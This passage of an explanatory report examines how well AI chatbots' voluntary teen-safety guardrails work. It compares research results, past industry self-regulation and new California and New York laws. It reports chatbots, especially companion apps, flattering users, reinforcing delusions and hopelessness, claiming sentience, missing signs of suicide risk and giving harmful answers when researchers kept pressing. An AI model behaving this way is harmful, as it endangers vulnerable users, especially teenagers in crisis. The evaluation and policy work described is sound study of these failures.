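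Two parents got no alert even though their accounts had been linked for long enough, so OpenAI's explanation can't account for every failure. But two alerts arrived within minutes, so triggering one evidently doesn't take weeks of sensitive conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail or to tell whether the country made a difference. Outsiders also can't see whether the software missed the danger or a human reviewer decided against contacting the parent.

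### Do written rules change the answers?

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what instructions to a model, such as OpenAI's under-18 principles, can achieve. They wrote a prompt based on those principles that told the model the user was aged 13 to 17. They ran 18 models with and without it through APIs, the connections developers use to build their own products. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager in 32,555 conversations, following clinician-written scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the replies against 22 safety criteria.

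| Type of failure | Without the teen prompt | With the teen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt helped every model, but mainly to avoid things it should not do. It made no difference to whether models responded to hints of suicidal thinking. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, which refused sexual role-play but missed times when it should have referred users for help. A model can follow a ban on flirting whenever flirting comes up, but an instruction to take suicide seriously doesn't help if the model fails to recognise the hint.

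Recognising a risk was not enough either. Nine of the models saved the reasoning they produced before replying. When that reasoning mentioned a risk but did not plan every step the criteria called for, 58% of the replies failed, compared with 14% when it planned every step. Models sometimes skipped a step because the teenager had already refused help, which is a natural response but a dangerous one in a crisis.

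Even with the prompt, failures on diagnosing mental health conditions also rose by 9.9 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. This matters because a worried teenager is quite likely to ask again.

Mock and colleagues checked their automated scoring against clinicians' ratings of 30 conversations. Overall agreement was high, but much of it was about whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement on whether a reply was good enough was only moderate. This makes the exact rates less trustworthy than the difference between the two columns, since the same model scored both.

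The rates may also overstate failures in the products that teenagers use, since companies add safeguards to their own apps. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of access in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, a peer-reviewed study led by RAND. They put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, 100 times each through the consumer sites and 100 times through APIs. On the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, the chatbots answered directly 4.6% of the time on the consumer sites and 24.8% of the time through APIs.

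This is some of the best evidence that the safeguards in consumer products have some effect. But on the next most dangerous group of questions, the consumer sites still answered directly 48.4% of the time, compared with 80.1% through APIs. A direct answer isn't always harmful, since advice to call a hotline counted as direct if the user had asked for help with suicidal thoughts.

Smaller developers who build on these models don't automatically get the extra safeguards. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, cites one in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps failed to redirect suicidal users to emergency services.

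### Companion apps

Companion apps did far worse than most general assistants in a test of the public versions of six products. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people with suicidal thoughts or plans, including a teenage boy and girl, in 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Another model flagged harmful chatbot behaviour, such as reinforcing hopelessness or taking the place of professional care.

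| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps often responded without judgement, but this did not make them safe. They referred users to crisis services at a rate of 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. Grok recognised the seriousness of the crisis in 85% of conversations but still produced many harmful replies.

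The scores have weaknesses. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but an OpenAI model applied them, and Liao and colleagues don't report that anyone checked its labels against human ones. The scoring might also have favoured OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Claude did even better. Such errors probably can't explain a gap as wide as 10% to 92.5%.

### Delusions, eating disorders and long conversations

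Newer models seem less likely to reinforce delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, ChatGPT-5, over more than 1,000 conversation turns. The newer model reinforced delusions less and referred users to outside help more appropriately, but it still flattered them and rarely disagreed with them. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o may therefore have helped some vulnerable users, including adults whom the teen settings don't cover.

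Chatbots' advice on eating disorders is often reasonable. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* found that two chatbots discouraged drastic weight loss but did not ask for more information before giving advice. ChatGPT's teen mode now has much the same fault. A clinician would want to know how much a teenager weighs and whether she has fainted before deciding how urgent the problem is.

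The evidence that guardrails weaken as conversations get longer is fairly consistent. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, quoted in the Raines' complaint, showed this decline. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Chatbots described themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and these claims were much more common in longer conversations. The study could not show whether the claims kept people talking or long conversations produced the claims.

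A few extra exchanges may not matter much, however. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) covered 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and extending those that had ended early to the full ten turns barely changed its results. Most tests stop after 10 or 20 exchanges, while Adam Raine's conversations went on for months, so the research provides little evidence about the users who may be most at risk.

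### Meta, Google and the companies' own figures

There is much less evidence on Meta's and Google's teen protections. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) covered Gemini and Meta AI, and rated chatbots an unacceptable risk for this use. Harrison Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes the report's finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, which the report considered closer to how teenagers really use chatbots. There is no publicly known independent test of Meta's parental controls for AI characters or of its suspension of those characters for teenagers.

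The tests of the underlying models give only indirect evidence. With the teen prompt, failure rates among the 18 models that Mock and colleagues tested ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google may give Gemini better instructions on teenagers' accounts than the researchers did, so these figures don't show how its teen product performs.

OpenAI publishes more safety results than most of its rivals. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The improvement is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the conversations and decided what counted as a good answer. Common Sense Media found no published safety data for individual features such as parental alerts, so families can't check whether those work.

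### Why one failure rate can mislead

Suppose ChatGPT misses 25% of warranted referrals, and each conversation is independent of the others. A teenager who brings up a crisis in four conversations would then have about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of being referred every time, and about a 68% chance of at least one miss.

A teenager's conversations are probably not independent. She is likely to describe the same problem in similar words each time, so a model that misses the signs once may well miss them again. In the extreme case, ChatGPT would miss the same quarter of teenagers every time, so they would never get a referral, and it would catch the rest every time. The average miss rate would still be 25%, and so would a teenager's chance of at least one miss.

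The results suggest that misses cluster by subject. ChatGPT never named a hotline in reply to the eating-disorder prompts, before or after the launch. A single average therefore overstates the risk of a miss for some teenagers and understates it for others.

A failure rate also depends on what the researchers count as one attempt. Mock and colleagues created about nine versions of each scenario and counted a model as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them. By that count, the overall failure rate without the teen prompt was 43.3%. In individual conversations, the rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a parent would probably assume the published figure described a single conversation.

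Persistence also raises the rate of harmful answers. In the October experiment that Brinsa describes, researchers judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, and 49 of those eventually produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98, or 82%. The 41% figure is a better guide to what happens when a teenager asks a dangerous question once, and the 82% figure to what happens when a teenager keeps trying. Neither measures how often teenagers get harmful answers overall, because the researchers chose difficult questions.

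OpenAI objected that researchers don't apply this method consistently across AI products. That is a good reason not to conclude that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals, but it doesn't make the harmful answers any safer. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that an earlier test by the same group found harmful content in 44% of replies to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The later test's similar figure doesn't prove that nothing has improved, because that test also covered eating disorders and drugs.

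### Do minors get the protection?

Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's age prediction with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle school, puberty and summer camp, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teen mode or asked for proof of age.

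OpenAI told Fried that its system relies on several signals, not just a stated age, and can take up to two weeks to reach a prediction. The test was too short to show that age prediction doesn't work. OpenAI also has some reason not to rely on one remark, because an adult may be joking or asking on behalf of a child.

But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in crisis. OpenAI said it adds some content protections while it decides, though weaker ones than in the teen mode, and the testers saw no change. OpenAI could apply the full teen protections as soon as a user claims to be 13, and lift them later if other signals point to an adult. That would inconvenience some adults for a few days but protect more children during the wait.

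Parental alerts also require linked accounts, and OpenAI is not known to have published the share of teenage users who have linked theirs. Without that figure and the age model's error rate, outsiders cannot calculate how many minors have the full set of protections.

No independent test of Character.AI's age checks since its November 2025 ban is publicly known either. A useful test would count how many accounts run by testers posing as minors could still hold open-ended chats, and for how long. Some of those accounts would need to give an adult birth date, because a teenager who declares her real age is easy to identify. The app's characters performed badly in the test by Liao and colleagues, so each minor who gets past the checks could face a serious risk.

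### Has harm fallen?

Nobody has shown that the voluntary guardrails have reduced harm to users. Almost all the studies measure what chatbots write to simulated users. Better answers should help real users too, but a teenager can ignore a hotline number that a chatbot gives her.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites the largest set of reports from teenagers themselves, a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That share is strikingly high, but respondents may have had very different things in mind, and nobody checked their accounts against transcripts. A single survey also can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking, but repeating the same questions every year would help.

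Deaths are too rare to show whether any one feature works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million teenage users would die by suicide in a year, and that a guardrail prevented five of those deaths. The total would typically vary by about 10 a year through chance alone, so a drop of five would be indistinguishable from chance.

Researchers could learn more from outcomes that happen more often, such as whether a distressed teenager told anyone. In RAND's survey, most of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot had not told anyone. That share should fall if referrals and alerts work, but it could also fall for other reasons, such as a school campaign. Researchers would therefore need to compare teenagers who had the guardrails with similar teenagers who did not.

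Character.AI's ban offered a chance for such a comparison, but no study of its effect on teenagers' mental health is publicly known. Researchers would have to follow the teenagers after they left, because some may have found friends or a therapist, while others may have moved to a companion app with fewer safeguards. OpenAI could run a study more easily because it introduced its teen mode gradually. It could compare teenagers who received the mode early with those who received it later, and ask both groups whether they had sought help.

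## What did earlier self-regulation under threat of law achieve?

The main chatbot guardrails are little more than a year old, so it is too early to know how well they will last. Other industries have regulated themselves under threat of law for longer, with very uneven results. American shops largely stopped selling violent video games to children. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary code cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. Researchers could confirm only about half of what AI companies promised the White House in 2023. When researchers tested social media safety features, more than half failed.

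### Video games

In December 1993, Senators Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games, including Mortal Kombat. Hours before it began, the industry announced that it would create a rating system, much as OpenAI announced age prediction on the day of the 2025 hearing. Lieberman still introduced a bill to create a federal rating commission, but said he would drop it if the companies agreed on their own system. The companies opened the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994.

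Wal-Mart, Toys "R" Us and other retailers agreed to stock only rated games, so publishers needed ratings to sell through them. But the retailers had not decided whether to refuse children who asked for games rated M, for players aged 17 and over. In 2000 the FTC sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops alone, and they bought M-rated games in 85% of attempts. Six years of ratings had given parents information but had done little to keep M-rated games from children.

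The FTC repeated the exercise for more than a decade. In 2003, for example, it sent teenagers to 899 cinemas and shops in 39 states (FTC, 2003). It also tested two other industries with voluntary age ratings or warning labels.

| Year of survey | Could buy an M-rated game | Could buy a ticket to an R-rated film | Could buy music with a parental advisory label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | Just under half | 85% |
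| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 83% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 2010 | 13% | A third | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 47% |

All three industries faced the same surveys and pressure from the same senators, so these can't fully explain why games improved most. Most of the large game retailers also belonged to an ESRB council that sent its own undercover shoppers to members twice a year, according to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009). In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy them, the FTC reported. Both ratings set the limit at 17, so the council's extra checks may explain the difference.

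Large chains also complied more often than smaller sellers. In 2006 the FTC found that national sellers let 35% of the teenagers buy an M-rated game, while regional and local sellers let 63% do so.

Legislators kept up the threat for years. Senators asked for a follow-up report within months of the first one, and the FTC (2001) told them that the music industry had not visibly responded. California banned the sale of violent games to minors, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in 2011 under the First Amendment. Shops were no more likely to sell M-rated games to teenagers in 2012 than in 2010, even though the threat of a sales ban had largely gone.

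The system worked less well online. In 2009 the FTC found that all six retail websites it checked would sell an M-rated game to anyone with a gift card, and that most mobile games had no ESRB rating. Rating bodies later added a label for games with loot boxes (random rewards that players pay for), but *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that compliance was unsatisfactory. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games against British industry rules and found that companies were breaking the rules without consequences.

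Even the good results from the FTC's shoppers measure only whether a child could buy a game. They cannot show whether children got the same games from parents or friends, or whether keeping the games from them prevented any harm. Research on chatbot guardrails also leaves open whether children get the same content elsewhere and whether the guardrails prevent harm.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry faced a vaguer threat. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Companies worried that the public, and perhaps legislators, would blame all of them for what the worst performers did.

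In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A decade after the code became a condition of membership, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

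King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study published in 2000, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic releases that plants must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. For each type of chemical production in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

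expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

Here size depends on the number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit the data. A plant that emitted more than expected got a positive score. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and counted a fall in the average as an improvement.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and, in the main analysis, improved more slowly. The difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look worse.

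King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen", because a company that had changed little could display the same commitment as one that had changed a lot. The same could happen with chatbots if parents treat the words "parental controls" as evidence of safety without knowing what the controls do.

Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox credited public pressure and greater efficiency for the drop, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An industry can therefore point to real progress that its voluntary code did not cause.

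Economists disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied Responsible Care at 3,278 plants and corrected for the possibility that certain kinds of companies chose to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list that study, along with one by King and Lenox, among those that found such programmes counterproductive, but they also cite research that found others quite effective.

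Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it began to require independent certification of every member, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

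He and Lenox give nuclear power as an example of a stronger arrangement. The industry's safety institute inspected plants and could take its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies and little price competition, so its success may be hard to copy.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. They were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The White House spoke of "decisive action" to keep Americans safe but created no way to check whether the companies complied.

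In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. They also averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults.

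A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. For example, it may have guarded its model weights well but published nothing, since describing security measures can weaken them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's claim that companies followed only half of the commitments appears to rest on this study, and it goes further than the evidence. A high score also doesn't prove that a promise changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but each had good commercial reasons to do so anyway.

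The scores provide almost no information about how chatbots treat children. "Protecting children" appeared in the commitments only as one item in a general list, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step. Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations. Eight months after the scoring cut-off, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

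President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments were separate from it, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. However, the officials who obtained the commitments have left, and the Trump administration is not known to have checked whether companies are keeping them.

### Teen protections on social media

In *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2025) collected 352 announcements about young users' safety that four social media platforms made between 2019 and 2024. Congress was considering the Kids Online Safety Act during much of that time. Meta launched Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, just before a House committee took up the bill. The accounts are private by default, restrict messages from strangers and mute notifications at night.

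*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the child-advocacy group Fairplay, describes tests of 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed for Instagram. Researchers set up test accounts in the roles of teenagers, supervising parents and strangers trying to contact a teenager. They found that 30 features were ineffective or no longer existed, nine helped but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised.

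Meta called the report "misleading" and "speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer. Fairplay had a reason to look for faults because it wants Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, but the university research group that helped run the tests does not endorse legislation.

In 2026 researchers from New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 35 of them worked and that a child could realistically find and use them. Of the other 51, eight failed only because they were too hard to find. The remaining 43, half of all the features tested, were missing or broken.

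Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, reported failure rates from 50% on TikTok to 73% on Snapchat. Snap objected that testers had deliberately bypassed protections in ways that ordinary users would not. That defence is weak where a misspelt search term was enough to get past a filter, and Instagram's search box suggested misspellings that could do so. Meta objected more convincingly that its prompt asking users to reconsider a cruel comment was not designed to appear between accounts that follow each other, so testers may have recorded a design choice as a fault.

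The two tests are not fully independent, because researchers at the same two universities worked on both. The 2026 test also left out parental controls, which companies say are an important part of their protection.

Protections that required nothing from the child worked best. Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default, and TikTok gave children under 13 a version without search or messaging. But LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) found that tools families must operate themselves were the largest category of change at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat from 2024 to 2026, whereas default protections had been the largest before that.

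Like TikTok's approach, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat removes the risky feature for users the company identifies as minors. ChatGPT's quiet hours and safety alerts work only if a family links its accounts, so social media's record gives less reason for confidence in them.

### Which conditions hold for chatbots?

Game shops were the only one of the four cases with all the conditions that might explain a good result.

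| Case | Outside measurement | Threat of law | Bottleneck | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games in shops | Repeated FTC surveys | Specific, and renewed for years | Large retail chains | Shops could refuse unrated games |
| Responsible Care, to 2000 | Public emissions data, but no audit of the code | General | None | Expulsion, never used |
| White House commitments | One study, using company documents | General | None | None |
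| Social media features | Tests in 2025 and 2026 | Specific, and renewed for years | None used | None from the industry |

One clear success is too few to show which condition mattered most. But chemical companies had to publish their emissions every year, and members of the industry's self-regulation program still did no better than other companies, so measurement without a penalty was apparently not enough. Social media companies faced years of hearings and bills, and more than half of the features tested still failed. If legislators respond to announcements and nobody tests the features, a company gains more from launching a new feature than from fixing an old one.

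Chatbots could fairly easily meet the condition of outside measurement. Testers could use the FTC's method for age checks, posing as 14-year-olds with false birth dates and counting how many still had adult accounts after two weeks. Crisis referrals would take more work to test. If a product passes all *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Target's 37 refusals were therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%. To show that a chatbot misses fewer than 5% of crises, testers would need about 60 successes in a row for each type of crisis.

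Those 60 tests would soon be out of date, because a company can change its chatbot the following week, whereas a boxed game stays the same after it is rated. Monthly testing seems feasible because Mock and colleagues simulated more than 32,000 conversations for one study, though clinicians would still have to check some of the scoring. No American regulator is known to run such tests regularly.

Chatbot companies face a real threat of law, and it may outlast any one bill because families and states can continue their lawsuits even if Congress passes nothing. The First Amendment also limits this threat less clearly than it limited the threat to games. The FTC accepted in 2000 that the amendment prevented the government from regulating the content of violent entertainment, but courts have not settled how far it protects what a chatbot writes.

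A bottleneck is harder to find for chatbots than for video games. Apple and Google could refuse companion apps that lack age checks, much as Wal-Mart could refuse unrated games. But people can also use chatbots through a web browser, and Xiao and Lund's findings suggest that app store rules do little good if nobody enforces them. Companies that supply models to smaller developers could require teen protections in their contracts, but a developer could switch to a model it can download and run itself.

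Sanctions from within the industry are the least likely of the four. Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other, as King and Lenox note, and a chatbot maker doesn't have to join any association. Character.AI, Snap and xAI received the FTC's 2025 orders about children and chatbots, but none was among the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Attorneys general can punish a company for breaking a public promise, but they have less to enforce against a start-up that has made none.

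## What do binding rules add, and what do they cost?

A statute binds OpenAI and a start-up that has made no promises equally. California and New York already require chatbot makers to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Both states passed much stricter laws in 2026, and most of the new duties begin in 2027. Those laws will require several guardrails that companies now offer voluntarily or not at all. They also turn guesses about good design into legal duties, and at least one of New York's rules could make a chatbot worse at spotting a crisis.

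### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, wherever the company is based. It exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that don't sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it's unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots.

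Some of the law's duties protect users of every age. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is not one. The company also can't let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details.

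When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not clearly cover written sexual role-play, so OpenAI's voluntary rules for teenagers are stricter than the law on the harm for which the evidence is strongest. If OpenAI's figures for teenagers' average daily use are right, few of them will use ChatGPT long enough to see the reminder.

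The word "knows" in the law is also unclear. ZwillGen, a law firm, asked when a company knows that it is talking to a minor. If OpenAI's age model estimates a 70% chance that a user is a minor, OpenAI arguably knows enough to act. A company that never estimates ages can more easily claim ignorance, so the law slightly discourages companies from estimating them.

From July 2027, companies must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the office will publish the data. The law requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" but doesn't say which methods qualify, according to the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. The counts will also be hard to interpret, because a company that reports 50,000 referrals may have missed 500 crises or 50,000, and some of its referrals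 may have gone to people asking about ADHD. To estimate a miss rate, clinicians would have to check a sample of conversations, which the law does not require.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Daily Journal notes that the law sets no civil penalties. A user whose chatbot failed 30 times to make a required referral might claim $30,000, far less than a wrongful-death award. But the company would also have to pay her lawyer if she won, so a lawyer could afford to take a case in which nobody had died. The law leaves all other duties in place, so a company can't defeat a claim like the Raines' just by showing that it complied.

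### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. In *Adam's Law*, a note for ZwillGen's clients, Eichen and Leong (2026) explain that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company therefore cannot avoid providing those protections by not checking ages.

Most companies will get the user's age from the phone, computer or app store, under a separate California law. Whoever sets up the device enters an age, and apps then get the user's age bracket from the device. This way, adults don't have to show an ID to every chatbot, but a child using a parent's tablet may still be treated as an adult.

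The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), turns off push notifications and memory of past conversations for children and limits them to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so a teenager whose parents never link an account has to keep them. By contrast, OpenAI currently leaves memory on and quiet hours off by default in most regions. The daily limit would hardly affect a typical ChatGPT user, but it would have affected many users of Character.AI, who spent far longer on the app.

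The law also lists 14 things that a company must take reasonable measures to prevent, including claims of sentience, romantic interest in a child, excessive flattery, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The phrase "reasonable measures" matters because a language model will sometimes break any rule. A company that has tested its chatbot and fixed the faults it found could defend itself over a single bad reply.

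Under California's chatbot law, a company that decides a child faces a credible and imminent threat can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is weaker than what Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, which said companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help families in court, since the transcript is usually their main evidence.

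Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent audits. The public will see only a general description of each company's safety policy. The state attorney general can obtain an audit report if there is cause, but the report remains confidential. Prosecutors can sue over violations, as can a child who suffers actual harm or a parent on the child's behalf. The summary in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful replies as grounds for family lawsuits, which leaves officials to enforce the audit and risk assessment requirements.

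The change from SB 243 to SB 1119 seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a date, so under California's usual rule they would lapse on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacements start six months later. Companies will probably keep their existing reminders, but no California law appears to require them during those months.

### New York's two laws

In its 2025 budget, New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots. According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*, the law requires recurring reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and referral to a crisis service for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The attorney general enforces the law, and the New York State Senate directed any penalties to a suicide prevention fund.

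The state's second law, S 9051, goes much further. It passed 137-0 and 60-0 in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, which includes ChatGPT and most homework helpers, although Tech Times wrote that the law targets companions and not general-purpose assistants. Teenagers can keep using these products, but without a dozen features that the law classifies as unsafe.

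Critics of chatbots have asked for many of the 12 prohibitions, such as those on promoting self-harm, producing sexual material, encouraging a child to keep secrets and claiming to have feelings. Others would change ordinary conversation. The law prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so ChatGPT could no longer name a favourite colour, as it did in Common Sense Media's test. It also prohibits flattery, while California's wording covers only excessive flattery.

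| | SB 243, California | Adam's Law, California | S 9051, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Age of users | Extra duties only for minors the company knows about | Determine age, or protect everyone as a child | Determine age, or remove the banned features for everyone |
| Memory | No rule | Off unless a parent allows it | No personal or health details from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours old |
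| Time | Reminder every three hours | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | No limit |
| Who can sue | Injured people | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm | The attorney general |

The rule on memory could do harm. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about dying, and on Tuesday writes that she has given away her guitar. A chatbot that could use Monday's message might recognise Tuesday's as a warning. S 9051 has no stated safety exception, whereas Adam's Law excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. New York also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Clinicians had criticised ChatGPT for asking too few questions in a crisis, and a cautious company might now make its chatbot ask even fewer. The attorney general can write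 regulations under the law, and should probably start with these two points.

Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. If each reply counted as a violation, 50 flattering replies could cost a company up to $1.25 million. Families can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on one office's priorities and budget.

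Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that several of the categories in New York's law are vague, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In the same article, Jim Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Both could be right, since a broad ban catches more bad behaviour but also more harmless behaviour.

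### Other states, and enforcement so far

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) counts 464 bills since 2025, including bills on AI in healthcare and other areas. Most bills never become law. One that did, Washington's HB 2225, requires disclosure and bars chatbots from producing sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors.

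Officials have so far relied mainly on older laws, such as the consumer-protection statutes behind the eight states' October suits against OpenAI. S 9051 and most of Adam's Law had not taken effect by early December, so it is too early to say whether the new statutes work better than the deception cases states can already bring.

### Italy and Australia

Italy has penalised a companion app without passing a law about chatbots. In February 2023 its data-protection authority quickly issued an emergency order telling Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and the absence of any real age check. Two years later, in 2025, it fined Luka €5 million under Europe's general privacy law. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing personal data and had no effective way to keep children out, though it said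 it excluded them.

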